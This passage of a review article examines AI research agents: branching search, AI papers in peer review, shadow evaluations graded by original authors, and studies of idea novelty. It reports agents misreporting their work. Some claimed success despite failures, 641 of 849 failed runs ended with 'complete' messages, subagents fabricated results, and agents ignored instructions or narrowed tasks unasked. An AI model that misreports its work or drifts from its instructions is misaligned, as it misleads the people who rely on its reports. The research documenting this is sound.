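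This finding also appears to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, who found that six of seven models on AutoLab produced a better next solution when they kept their memory. Both could be true. Memory stops an agent from repeating failures, which should make its next attempt better on average. But, as Smith observed, reading past work also tends to lead to similar work, and over a long run, variety can matter more than a good average if a verifier picks out the best attempts.

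Researchers differ on what to keep during a long run. Cai and colleagues keep all the files, while Tan and colleagues keep only the best program. Farahbakhsh and colleagues record every idea and result in a database, where each new agent looks up what it needs. No experiment has yet compared the three approaches with everything else held equal.

### New ideas or better selection?

Fork-and-flush could work by leading agents to new ideas or by giving the verifier more attempts to choose from. The best evidence that it leads to new ideas comes from the shape-packing task. In one run, the scaffold branched after using about 71% of the budget. Three of the four new agents stayed where they were on the map. The fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step in a single run, and the branched run went on to score 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. With the second mapping method,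 the jump was only ten times a typical step, but that was still more than twice the largest step in any single run.

That agent did change its approach, but its new approach fell in a basin that Cai and colleagues had identified from the single runs' submissions. Other copies of the same agent had already reached that basin without help, so the model could come up with the idea from scratch, even though it was new to this run.

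On the rectangle puzzle, the best fork-and-flush run scored 105.6, while no single run reached 60, so fork-and-flush did much more than pick the best solution that single runs had found. But a much higher score doesn't require a new idea. In at least one run on that puzzle, all the branches stayed close to where they had split, and the improvement came from refining the existing approach.

Telling agents to be original had no measurable effect on which branches won. In each round, two of the four new agents were told to choose a different approach, even if results got worse at first. One of these two won in 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The instruction may still have changed what the agents tried, since this figure counts only the winners. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results from prompting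 an agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The prompt changed where the search began, but the agent still tended to settle for the first defensible answer. An external program that prevented it from stopping made it search further, although one such run ended with the original baseline as its answer.

Selection can also discard good ideas. Each new branch gets about 6% of the budget, and the scaffold then keeps only the best one. This is still a keep-or-discard rule, but it applies to hours of work instead of a single edit. The longer trial can make a difference. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs on the simulated processor, a team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After the restart, a new agent tried a different way of reading data. Its first version was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the old record. The agent then added a technique from another agent's program and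 reached 1,136. Greedy search would have discarded the idea after the first test. Fork-and-flush would have given it more time, but would still discard an idea that needed more than its branch's share of the budget to produce an improvement.

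## What happens when there is no score?

Fork-and-flush needs a verifier to choose between branches. An open-ended task has none, so the agent has to judge for itself which line of work is worth continuing, and evaluators need another way to judge the result. They usually have the agent write a paper and ask people to review it.

### AI papers in peer review

A workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference accepted one of The AI Scientist's three submissions. This is not a strong result, because the workshop accepted most papers. The system's makers withdrew the accepted paper, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reports a stronger result for its system Zochi, which had a paper accepted at ACL, the main conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript, reviewed it before submission and helped answer the reviewers.

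Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that having a paper accepted is weak evidence of research ability. One reason is that reviewing is inconsistent. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

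Developers also choose what to submit and what to report, so one acceptance can hide many rejections, much as the best of several runs can hide failures. Fujimura (2026) points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that the AI Scientist's developers picked its most promising complete outputs for the workshop.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), at the research group Lossfunk, built a pipeline of six agents to take an idea through to a paper, with Claude Code running the experiments. Three of their four attempts failed, as they report in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. One of the failed attempts was meant to combine a model of an unpredictable environment with a tree search that plans ahead. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and Claude Code replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method. The test was also too easy to show whether the new method was better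 than the baseline, because both avoided nearly every disaster.

The fourth attempt took a method for catching language models' made-up answers and used it to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The paper showed where the method fails. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer rated it a borderline accept, and one of the three AI reviewers gave it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses.

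People did much of the judging. Trehan and Chopra chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers the ideas built on, and they ended most of the failing experiments themselves. They also edited the accepted paper twice, toning down its claims the second time. Left alone, the agents tended to report success despite obvious failures.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who already knew the problem in depth. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, an agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade what the agent produces.

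The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas of language models. Training a model to be more cheerful changes its parameters, and the difference between the old and new parameters can be treated as a "cheerful" direction. The agent had to find out whether researchers could measure and combine such directions to control a model's personality.

The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change without reducing accuracy. The alarm also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

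Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling the language model, separate credit for graphics processors, and open access to the web. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The original authors wrote the questions and helped set the budgets, but gave no hints about promising approaches. They then graded the papers as they would for a conference:

| | Personas | TabPFN alarm |
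|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's co-authors estimated the chance of a weak accept or better. Their median estimate was 30%, so the rejections surprised few of them.

### Six days on one question

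In the personas run, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to evaluate three methods. It tried the first, saw some encouraging results and dropped the other two. It stopped exploring after about five hours.

The agent set out to show that training a trait into a model also changes behaviour that the training didn't cover. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim. David Africa, the original author who reviewed the paper, thought this result was largely due to the agent's data. The training texts were small sets that the agent had written or generated itself, and the effects it was looking for are hard to produce even with better data. Its main measure was also weak. It counted words from a list for each trait, so a model trained on cheerful text could score as more cheerful just by repeating the vocabulary.

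The agent repeated the negative finding on larger models instead of building a better test, then wrote a draft. A subagent that could see only the finished PDF reviewed the draft and gave it 3 out of 10. The agent then ran the follow-up experiments the reviewer had asked for. One compared the agent's method with a rival that alters a model's internal signals while it runs, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

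After that, the agent mostly answered criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It reported that the paper was finished, although its own reviewer still rated the work below acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another 24 hours, which are included in the six days. The agent spent nine of those hours on a new method, which failed decisively. It recorded the failure and stopped.

Africa described the final paper as "dense and heavily hedged", but he found one result interesting. The agent had trained a model to imitate the style of misaligned answers, and the model did not go on to give seriously misaligned ones.

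### Five failure modes

The TabPFN run went much the same way. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using artificial changes to the data to test them. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that signals from inside the model don't help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work.

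Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes in the logs. The first is *poor judgment about what publishable research requires*. Both agents rejected promising ideas using data that were too small or too artificial to be conclusive, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.

They also lacked *creative problem solving*. When an experiment fails, a researcher might redesign it or reframe the question. The agents usually made a smaller claim instead, and Africa observed that the hypotheses in his run "grew narrower and less interesting".

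*Ineffective backtracking* made this worse. The agents reran individual experiments but never restarted a project, even when they had most of their time left. They could have handed the question to a subagent with an empty history, but they rarely did, although they routinely used subagents for other jobs.

*Poor resource awareness* is the easiest to measure. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235, each around 40% of the budget, although both could check their spending at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents underestimate how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from human writing. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in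 an afternoon.

The last is *instruction drift*, in which agents acknowledge a rule early on and later ignore it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents also ignored their exploration schedules, and one never used its prepaid credit for its best reviewing tool. The scaffold periodically shortened the agents' history, and the researchers think this made the agents less likely to follow the instructions.

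The five failure modes overlap. The TabPFN agent, for example, gave up on six approaches in 14 hours and never returned to the problem, which could count as poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a failure to backtrack. The five modes therefore may not be separate defects that developers could fix one by one.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Nine of the 11 co-authors who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The only technical problem that needed human help was a bug in OpenClaw. In ResearchGym, by contrast, an agent with an older model spent an evening waiting for a job that had already crashed.

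Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The researchers also found no significant reward hacking, which here would have meant hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more convincing. Seven of 11 co-authors had expected selective reporting, but the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. When a replication seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative result, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents made up or misreported results five times across the runs, and the main agent caught every case.

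### Recognising weak research and repairing it

The agents' reviewing subagent had found many of the problems that made the papers fail. Over at least fifteen rounds of review, it never recommended acceptance. It objected that the failure of six statistics didn't prove that none would work, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. On the personas paper, it objected that the traits were hand-picked and asked how a fixed word list could distinguish a wordy answer from a change of topic.

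The agents were poor at deciding which criticisms mattered. The reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Adding a caveat is also much easier than adding a new dataset, and it does make a claim easier to defend. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty about its limitations but gave it the lowest possible grade.

The agents also put too much weight on favourable feedback. One of their external tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviewers were far more negative, but both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

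If AI reviewers can recognise weak research, developers could train agents to satisfy them, much as they train agents against a verifier. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but acknowledge that their study can't establish that the reviewers are accurate. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected every paper would have matched the subagent's record. A proper test would include good papers and check whether the reviewer can tell them from bad ones. There are also signs that AI reviewers are too lenient, since the subagent mostly gave "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

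Agents can be much worse at judging their own work when there is no separate reviewer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message saying the work was complete.

### How much can two papers show?

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative than the number of failures, because they show similar mistakes in both runs and in two earlier pilot runs without extended reasoning. But both questions required a new method good enough for a top conference, and agents might do better on more incremental research.

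The reviewers weren't blind either. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Africa wrote in his notes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. A blind reviewer wouldn't have held that against it. Still, others can check the word lists, the artificial data and the excess pages, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews along with much of the agents' work. Bias might explain a grade of 3 where another reviewer would give a 4, but it's less likely to explain a 1.

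Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human help. They disclose this, and they recruited co-authors who disagree with them. Several of the team's decisions favoured the agents, including the extra day and a request to make the papers more readable. But the team also required the agents to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had failed, and this may have hurt them by pushing the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan, both members of the core team, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they would like the core team for future evaluations to include "adversarial collaborators".

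The most serious objection is that a better scaffold might have changed the result. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, an outside expert says that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold could solve some of the problems. Eight of the 12 surveyed co-authors had also said beforehand that a stronger scaffold might rescue a failed run.

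Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold sent it a new review and an instruction to continue. This agent clearly improved on the earlier attempt by using a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

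*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) is a much larger study, with 800 runs on 100 research tasks. All eight combinations of model and scaffold failed in the same ways, mainly by not checking results, revising them or questioning the approach. The study attributes the problem to the models. That may be right, but the shared failures only rule out a fault in one particular scaffold, since all the scaffolds could lack something useful. On Causal Discovery Bench, models given a written procedure ran controlled experiments that they hadn't run before. No one has shown that a procedure could do the same for open-ended research, and when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, its changes didn't fix the main problems.

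### Lack of creativity or lock-in?

The co-authors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they were locked into their early conclusions and couldn't use feedback. If they were locked in, a new agent with an empty history might find a better approach, as happened in some of the fork-and-flush runs, but starting again won't help if the model can't think of one.

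Each time the OpenClaw bug occurred, the scaffold cleared the session and pointed the agent back to its project files with a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and neither agent rethought its project afterwards. That is some evidence against the idea that the chat history alone prevented them from doing so. But the files still contained the earlier conclusions, which may have locked each new session into the same approach. A better test would give a new agent the original question and the raw results, without the old agent's interpretation of them.

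### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. Until then, the closest test of newer models is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. About half of the tasks were exploratory, such as finding where a theory stops working. For each task, the scientist listed the conditions a successful paper had to meet, and the agents could read the list.

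Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit, and took an average of about 14 hours per paper. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims about work the agent hadn't done, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. Only three agents passed that check: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four.

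Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, was one of the nine agents, and none of its 15 papers passed the integrity check. These results seem to contradict the finding that agents reported their work honestly, but the two studies used very different standards. Lee and colleagues required a paper to pass every item, so a single wrong number could fail it. Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to deceive, and they had also told the main agent to double-check what its subagents reported. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as "not honest", but some may only contain careless mistakes.

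The grading is also less independent than in a shadow evaluation. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, applied the scientists' conditions. It had the best integrity record of the nine, and it may have favored its own papers, although it failed all of them on at least one condition. In the logs, agents made some familiar mistakes, such as checking their own work leniently, backtracking too little, and reducing the scope of the task without being asked.

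Fujimura also let an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol choose its own question, research it on a laptop and write a paper. The agent did this five times, and Fujimura reported every run. An AI reviewer from another company recomputed each study and found problems of interpretation, which the agent then fixed. This shows that agents can correct some kinds of mistake when a reviewer points them out. Other AI models judged the final papers to be at or near workshop level, but no human experts graded them, so the doubts about AI reviewers apply here too.

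In the 13 development runs, the agents wrote their own questions, but a sentence or two chosen by a person had a large influence on what the questions were about. With no guidance on the subject, an agent thought of two ideas, picked an exact calculation in a classical probability problem, and finished in 12 minutes, though it had three hours. When told to work in computer science under tight limits on storage and computing, an agent produced 15 candidate questions, seven of them about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. It seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions. With an added sentence suggesting societal problems and public data, and an instruction not to use the resource limits as a source of ideas, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about societal problems.

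The newest models may now be better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' initial ideas impressed the reviewers, but their experiments fell short. Part of the difference between the two findings may be that planning a good study is easier than carrying it out, especially when the first results are disappointing.

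## Do agents reach distant ideas or only near ones?

Suppose an idea needs five separate changes to a program, and each trial has a 10% chance of proposing the right next one. A greedy search keeps a change only if it improves the score. If each of the five changes improves the score on its own, the search needs about ten trials per change, or 50 in all. If the score improves only when all five are in place, the search discards any it finds separately, so a single trial has to propose all five together. The chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the search needs about 100,000 trials.

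Most problems probably fall somewhere between these cases. The table gives the average number of trials a greedy search needs.

| When the score improves | 10% chance per change | 50% chance per change |
|---|---|---|
| After every change | 50 | 10 |
| After the second, fourth and fifth | 210 | 10 |
| After the third and fifth | 1,100 | 12 |
| Only after the fifth | 100,000 | 32 |

If the score improves once along the way, after the third of the five changes, the search takes 1,100 trials instead of 100,000. Better guesses matter most when the score shows the least about progress. Raising the chance of guessing each change correctly from 10% to 50% makes the search five times as fast when every change improves the score, and about 3,000 times as fast when only the full set does. An agent that understood why the five changes belong together could therefore reach ideas that would take blind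 search too many trials to find.

Keeping failed programs doesn't solve the problem by itself. A tree search can build on a change that lowered the score, but it has no basis for choosing that change over the others that also lowered it. With ten equally plausible changes at each step, there are 100,000 possible programs after five steps.

### Peaks, valleys and stepping stones

Biologists describe such problems with a *fitness landscape*, in which every possible design is a point on a map and its score is the height there. Greedy search only moves uphill, so it reaches the top of a smooth landscape with one peak. On a rugged landscape with many peaks, it stops at the first peak it reaches, even if another is higher, because every small step from there leads down. The idea basins that Cai and colleagues mapped correspond to these peaks, but are drawn as valleys.

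Landscapes become rugged when changes affect one another. Five changes that can each be on or off give 32 designs, and each design has five neighbours that differ from it by one change. If every change helps regardless of the others, there is only one peak, meaning a design that scores higher than all its neighbours. If the scores were completely random, each design would have a 1/6 chance of being a peak, so there would be about five peaks on average. With 20 changes and random scores, there would be about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million designs.

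A near-miss idea is useful if the final solution contains it and the search keeps it long enough to build on. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, a new way of reading data at first made the program slower, but it led to a record once the agent added a second technique. An agent can also list its rejected changes and try them together, as Claude Fable 5 did with pairs in the NanoGPT speedrun. With twenty rejected changes, testing all 190 pairs would take two nights at the pace of Karpathy's autoresearch, while testing all 15,504 sets of five would take about five months.

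Other near misses lead away from the solution. In the small image classifier, each trim to the ordinary layers might bring the network closer to its target, but the trims don't prepare for the compact layer, and the agent may have to undo some of them. As the trimmed network improves, it also becomes harder for a rough first version of a network with the compact layer to beat it.

An idea's distance can also depend on the kind of change it makes, not only the number of changes. Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and machines, described three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, *exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, and *transformational* creativity changes the rules so that previously excluded ideas become possible. The compact layer with its two supporting changes is exploratory, because it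 stays within existing rules even though it takes several changes to reach. If everyone had assumed that each layer must have its own parameters, a network that uses one layer many times over would be transformational, because dropping that assumption allows designs that no amount of trimming would reach.

*Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into search procedures for language models. It separates a problem's fixed requirements from the rules that a solver could change. The exploratory procedure keeps those rules and searches near earlier solutions, while the transformational procedure proposes new rules first. With GPT-4o, the transformational procedure did best on two loosely constrained tasks with clear goals, designing an electricity tariff and traffic control for a one-lane bridge. On 100 tasks that asked for a scientific hypothesis,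 a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, did best with the exploratory procedure, which won 32.7% of its comparisons, against 25.5% for the second-best of the seven methods.

These were small tests on old models, and a language model judged the scientific hypotheses. The transformational procedure sometimes found a worthwhile change to the rules, but the model didn't carry the consequences of that change through to the final hypothesis. Working out what follows from a changed assumption may take most of the research, even if the change itself can be stated in one sentence.

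### How far do AI ideas move from their sources?

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured the distance between AI-generated ideas and the papers that prompted them. They gave five idea-generating systems the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for novel ideas. Four of the systems could also search the earlier literature. Each system ran with four open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters and with GPT-5.4. The systems produced 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields.

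To compare ideas with papers, a language model first describes each one in the same format, as a research question and a method. An embedding model then converts that text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Tang and Yang average the vectors of the five starting papers to get a central direction c. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the distance of an idea with vector e is

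distance = 1 − e · c

An idea that points in the same direction as the centre has a distance of 0, and one at right angles to it has a distance of 1.

In all 12 fields, AI ideas were closer to the starting papers than human work was. Their average distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for human papers from the following year that cited at least one of the starting papers. The lowest average, 0.265, was for a system that wrote each idea in one go, without searching the literature. The highest was 0.382, for Agent Laboratory, which stages a discussion between an AI postdoc and an AI PhD student. Ideas from GPT-5.4 averaged 0.289, less than the 0.337 for the much smaller Llama 3.1, although GPT-5.4 worked only on a sample of papers from 2022.

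The comparison with human papers isn't quite fair. The AI systems had to base their ideas on all five starting papers, while a human paper needed to cite only one of them, perhaps just for a standard technique, and could be about something else. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if people and AI systems had the same tendency to explore distant ideas.

Tang and Yang also found that 90.4% of the AI ideas used a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% asked a new research question. This looks more like exploration than transformation. But they don't report the same percentages for human papers, and many human researchers also spend their careers applying new methods to old questions.

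### Does distance track scientific value?

Tang and Yang estimate an idea's potential impact from the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it, adjusted for research area and year. AI ideas score 0.387 and the human follow-up papers score 0.492. But when they tested the measure on human papers, its correlation with actual citations was only 0.155. They also don't explain why the overall AI score is lower than each of the five systems' scores.

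Even if we accept the measure, greater distance isn't associated with greater impact. The system that stayed closest to the starting papers scored 0.423 for impact, slightly above Agent Laboratory's 0.411. GPT-5.4 stayed closer than any other model and was the only one to match the human papers (0.472 against 0.464).

Experts' opinions are a more direct test. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 language models proposed hypotheses about the central puzzles of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The 6,749 scientists who wrote the papers rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt them.

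Bao and colleagues tried to predict which of two hypotheses an author would find more novel. The embedding distance between a hypothesis and the original puzzle, a measure similar to the one Tang and Yang use, did about as well as chance. But the more a hypothesis resembled the author's own, the less novel the author found it. Embeddings may therefore capture something about novelty, but distance from the starting material seems to be a poor measure of it, because a hypothesis can be far from the puzzle simply by being irrelevant.

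An embedding could also make the opposite error and understate how far apart two ideas are. If a whole field believes that a drug works, the hypothesis that it doesn't would be radical, but an embedding may well place the two hypotheses close together because they use almost the same words. Every model in the study proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than people did.

The ratings also show how human selection could keep research close to existing ideas. Authors preferred hypotheses similar to their own, and their willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on its perceived probability as on its novelty. A scientist choosing from an agent's list would tend to pick a near idea even if the list contained distant ones, and a program trained to imitate those choices would probably do the same.

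### Joining two nearby concepts

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas by type instead of measuring distance. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine language models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed their own ideas.

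The researchers' taxonomy has two parts. One gives seven reasons for doing the research, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation, a risk of failure or a shortage of resources. The other gives seven kinds of contribution, such as a formal derivation, a new tool or an extension to new cases. A language model labelled every idea, after a check on 150 papers had shown close agreement with two of the researchers. The largest differences were these:

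| | Human ideas | AI ideas, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is that separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| The contribution is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

Agents repeatedly take a prominent technical concept and join it to another one nearby. In Tang and Yang's study, for example, an AI system started from papers about neural networks that learn from graphs, including one on random walks, one on a "polynomial" form of attention and one on relationships between labels. It proposed PolyWalk-LR, which combines random walks, polynomial attention and a matrix of label relationships. Anyone who had read the abstracts could have predicted this, so although it is a combination in Boden's terms, it is hardly an unfamiliar one.

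In Chen and colleagues' closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main action in 34.2% of the models' ideas, compared with 2.35% of human ideas, while "replace" was the main action in 0.92% of the models' ideas and 9.13% of human ones. Reasoning at length before answering increased the tendency to combine existing work. For Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Giving the models summaries of the full papers didn't help either.

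Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models covered a wider range of hypotheses than other models, which seems to contradict this. The two results could both be right, because a model can propose ideas about many different subjects and still use the same kind of step to reach each one.

The setup may partly explain the preference for connections. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, and connecting those papers is an obvious response. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but the models still had only those few papers to work from.

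A more important difference is that the human ideas came from finished research. Researchers often decide to replace a component after an experiment shows that it fails. The models hadn't run any experiments, so they had little chance to discover such failures. This part of the gap might reflect a lack of experience rather than imagination, and models could gain that experience by running experiments repeatedly and learning from the results.

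### Searching where researchers don't look

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, let a separate program choose which concepts to combine. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, each describing a technique or mechanism. One small model learned which blocks tend to appear together in a paper, and it scores how *coherent* a new combination is. Another learned which blocks tend to appear in the work of the same researcher. A combination counts as *available* if several existing authors have backgrounds close to it. After putting both scores on the same scale, the program ranks each combination by

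F = (1 − β) · coherence + β · unavailability

The program scores all 3.35 million sets of three blocks. With β at 0, it picks the sets most like real papers, and with β at 1, it picks the ones existing researchers are least likely to think of. A language model then writes up the highest-scoring sets as research ideas.

With β at 0.7, the method's 300 ideas were as varied as about 225 completely different ones. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 57 when it produced each idea in response to a separate request, but 198 when it wrote all 300 in a single conversation. Much of the narrowness of language models may therefore come from asking them the same question repeatedly without showing them their earlier answers, a problem that an agent with a record of its past experiments doesn't have.

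Random combinations easily produce variety, so Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their method could anticipate real research. They rebuilt it using only pre-2025 papers, had it shortlist 10,000 of 1.14 million possible combinations, and counted how many appeared in 2025 papers.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | Combinations found in 2025 papers | Of these, never together in an earlier paper |
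|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected from a random shortlist | 21 | 12 |

Giving unavailability some weight helped the method find combinations that were actually new. At a weight of 0.6, though, it found barely more of them than a random shortlist would, and the researchers generated their ideas at 0.7. That weight may be too high, or distant ideas may take longer than a year to appear. A one-year test can't distinguish between these explanations.

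Ten human raters gave the new method's ideas and Claude's the same average score, 4.03, and gave random combinations 3.75. With only ten ideas from each method, this gap could easily be chance. It may also be small because a fluent write-up makes almost any combination sound reasonable. An automated research system then ran preliminary experiments on the ideas and wrote reports, and an AI judge ranked them. The random combinations now did much worse, with an average rank percentile of 0.295, compared with 0.574 for Claude's ideas and 0.633 for the new method's. Experiments seem to reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a written proposal.

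The experiments also made Claude's research less varied. Only two of its ten ideas began as interpretability projects, which study what happens inside a model, but eight of the ten final reports were about interpretability. None of the ten ideas from the new method shifted toward interpretability. Running experiments in a loop can therefore lead an agent back to familiar topics, even if it also gives the agent a chance to learn from failures. The samples are small, and two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work and that sells research-discovery tools.

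The method can only combine existing concepts. It could have combined the compact layer with a new learning rate, but it couldn't have invented the layer.

### Giving the model different papers

A simpler way to widen the search is to change what the model reads. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, collected 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. Each model wrote some ideas from the topic alone and others from the topic plus the titles and abstracts of eight papers chosen by one of five methods.

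Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without any papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods for choosing papers produced ideas that were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than those written without papers. The fifth method, which followed chains of citations, gave no increase, probably because it chose such similar sets of papers. Asking for more ideas from the same papers didn't make up for the lack of new papers. This also affects how we interpret Tang and Yang's results, since each of their ideas began from a single set of five papers.

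The models relied on some of the papers they were given more than others. Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the text of an idea. In 79.3% of cases, only one or two papers ranked as the most influential source across all parts of the idea. The paper listed first had 22% to 35% of the total influence, even after the researchers shuffled the order. An equal share would have been 12.5%.

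For models released in 2026, the average advantage in variety disappeared. The newer models produced more varied ideas without any papers, so reading added less. Ratings of novelty against the wider literature also hardly differed between the methods. Varied reading can make ideas differ more from one another, but there's little evidence so far that it makes them more original. Wang and colleagues also cite Heuresis, a study in which different search strategies changed the quality and novelty of ideas without improving the best trade-off between the two.

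### People take short steps too

Defenders of AI research agents can reply that most human research also stays close to existing ideas. The typically human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study replaced one weak component or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey liked ideas close to their own.

Small improvements can also add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the 77 human records that METR counted cut training time by about 4% on average, and together they made training 31 times faster. If agents can keep finding improvements of that size, they may not need distant ideas to be useful.

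But those records came from 36 people, who presumably had different habits and backgrounds. A group can explore a wide range of ideas even if each member explores only nearby ones. Copies of one model vary much less, and even different models can produce similar ideas. When Chen and colleagues gave the same papers to two models from different companies, the models' ideas were more similar to each other (0.83) than to the human one (0.72 and 0.78).

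Agents could also make up for short steps by running many quick trials. The 100,000 trials in the five-change example are only a tenth of the number of samples FunSearch drew. At 12 experiments an hour, they would take almost a year on one processor, or three to four days on a hundred. If each trial took two and a half hours, the typical length in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, they would take 28 years on one processor.

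Brute force of this kind works only if the model proposes every necessary change reasonably often. If it proposes one of the five changes in 0.1% of trials instead of 10%, the expected number of trials rises from 100,000 to 10 million. Repetition also lengthens the search, as Claude's 300 separate answers showed.

The search also needs a verifier that can recognise the successful combination. For an open-ended question, somebody would have to judge 100,000 attempts. Every task in AutoLab has a score, yet only three of the best 252 solutions counted as novel, though its agents made far fewer attempts than this kind of search would need. Running many quick trials is most likely to reach distant ideas in parts of mathematics where a computer can check a candidate in seconds, and AI systems have made some of their most surprising finds there.

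## What have AI systems discovered through their own search?

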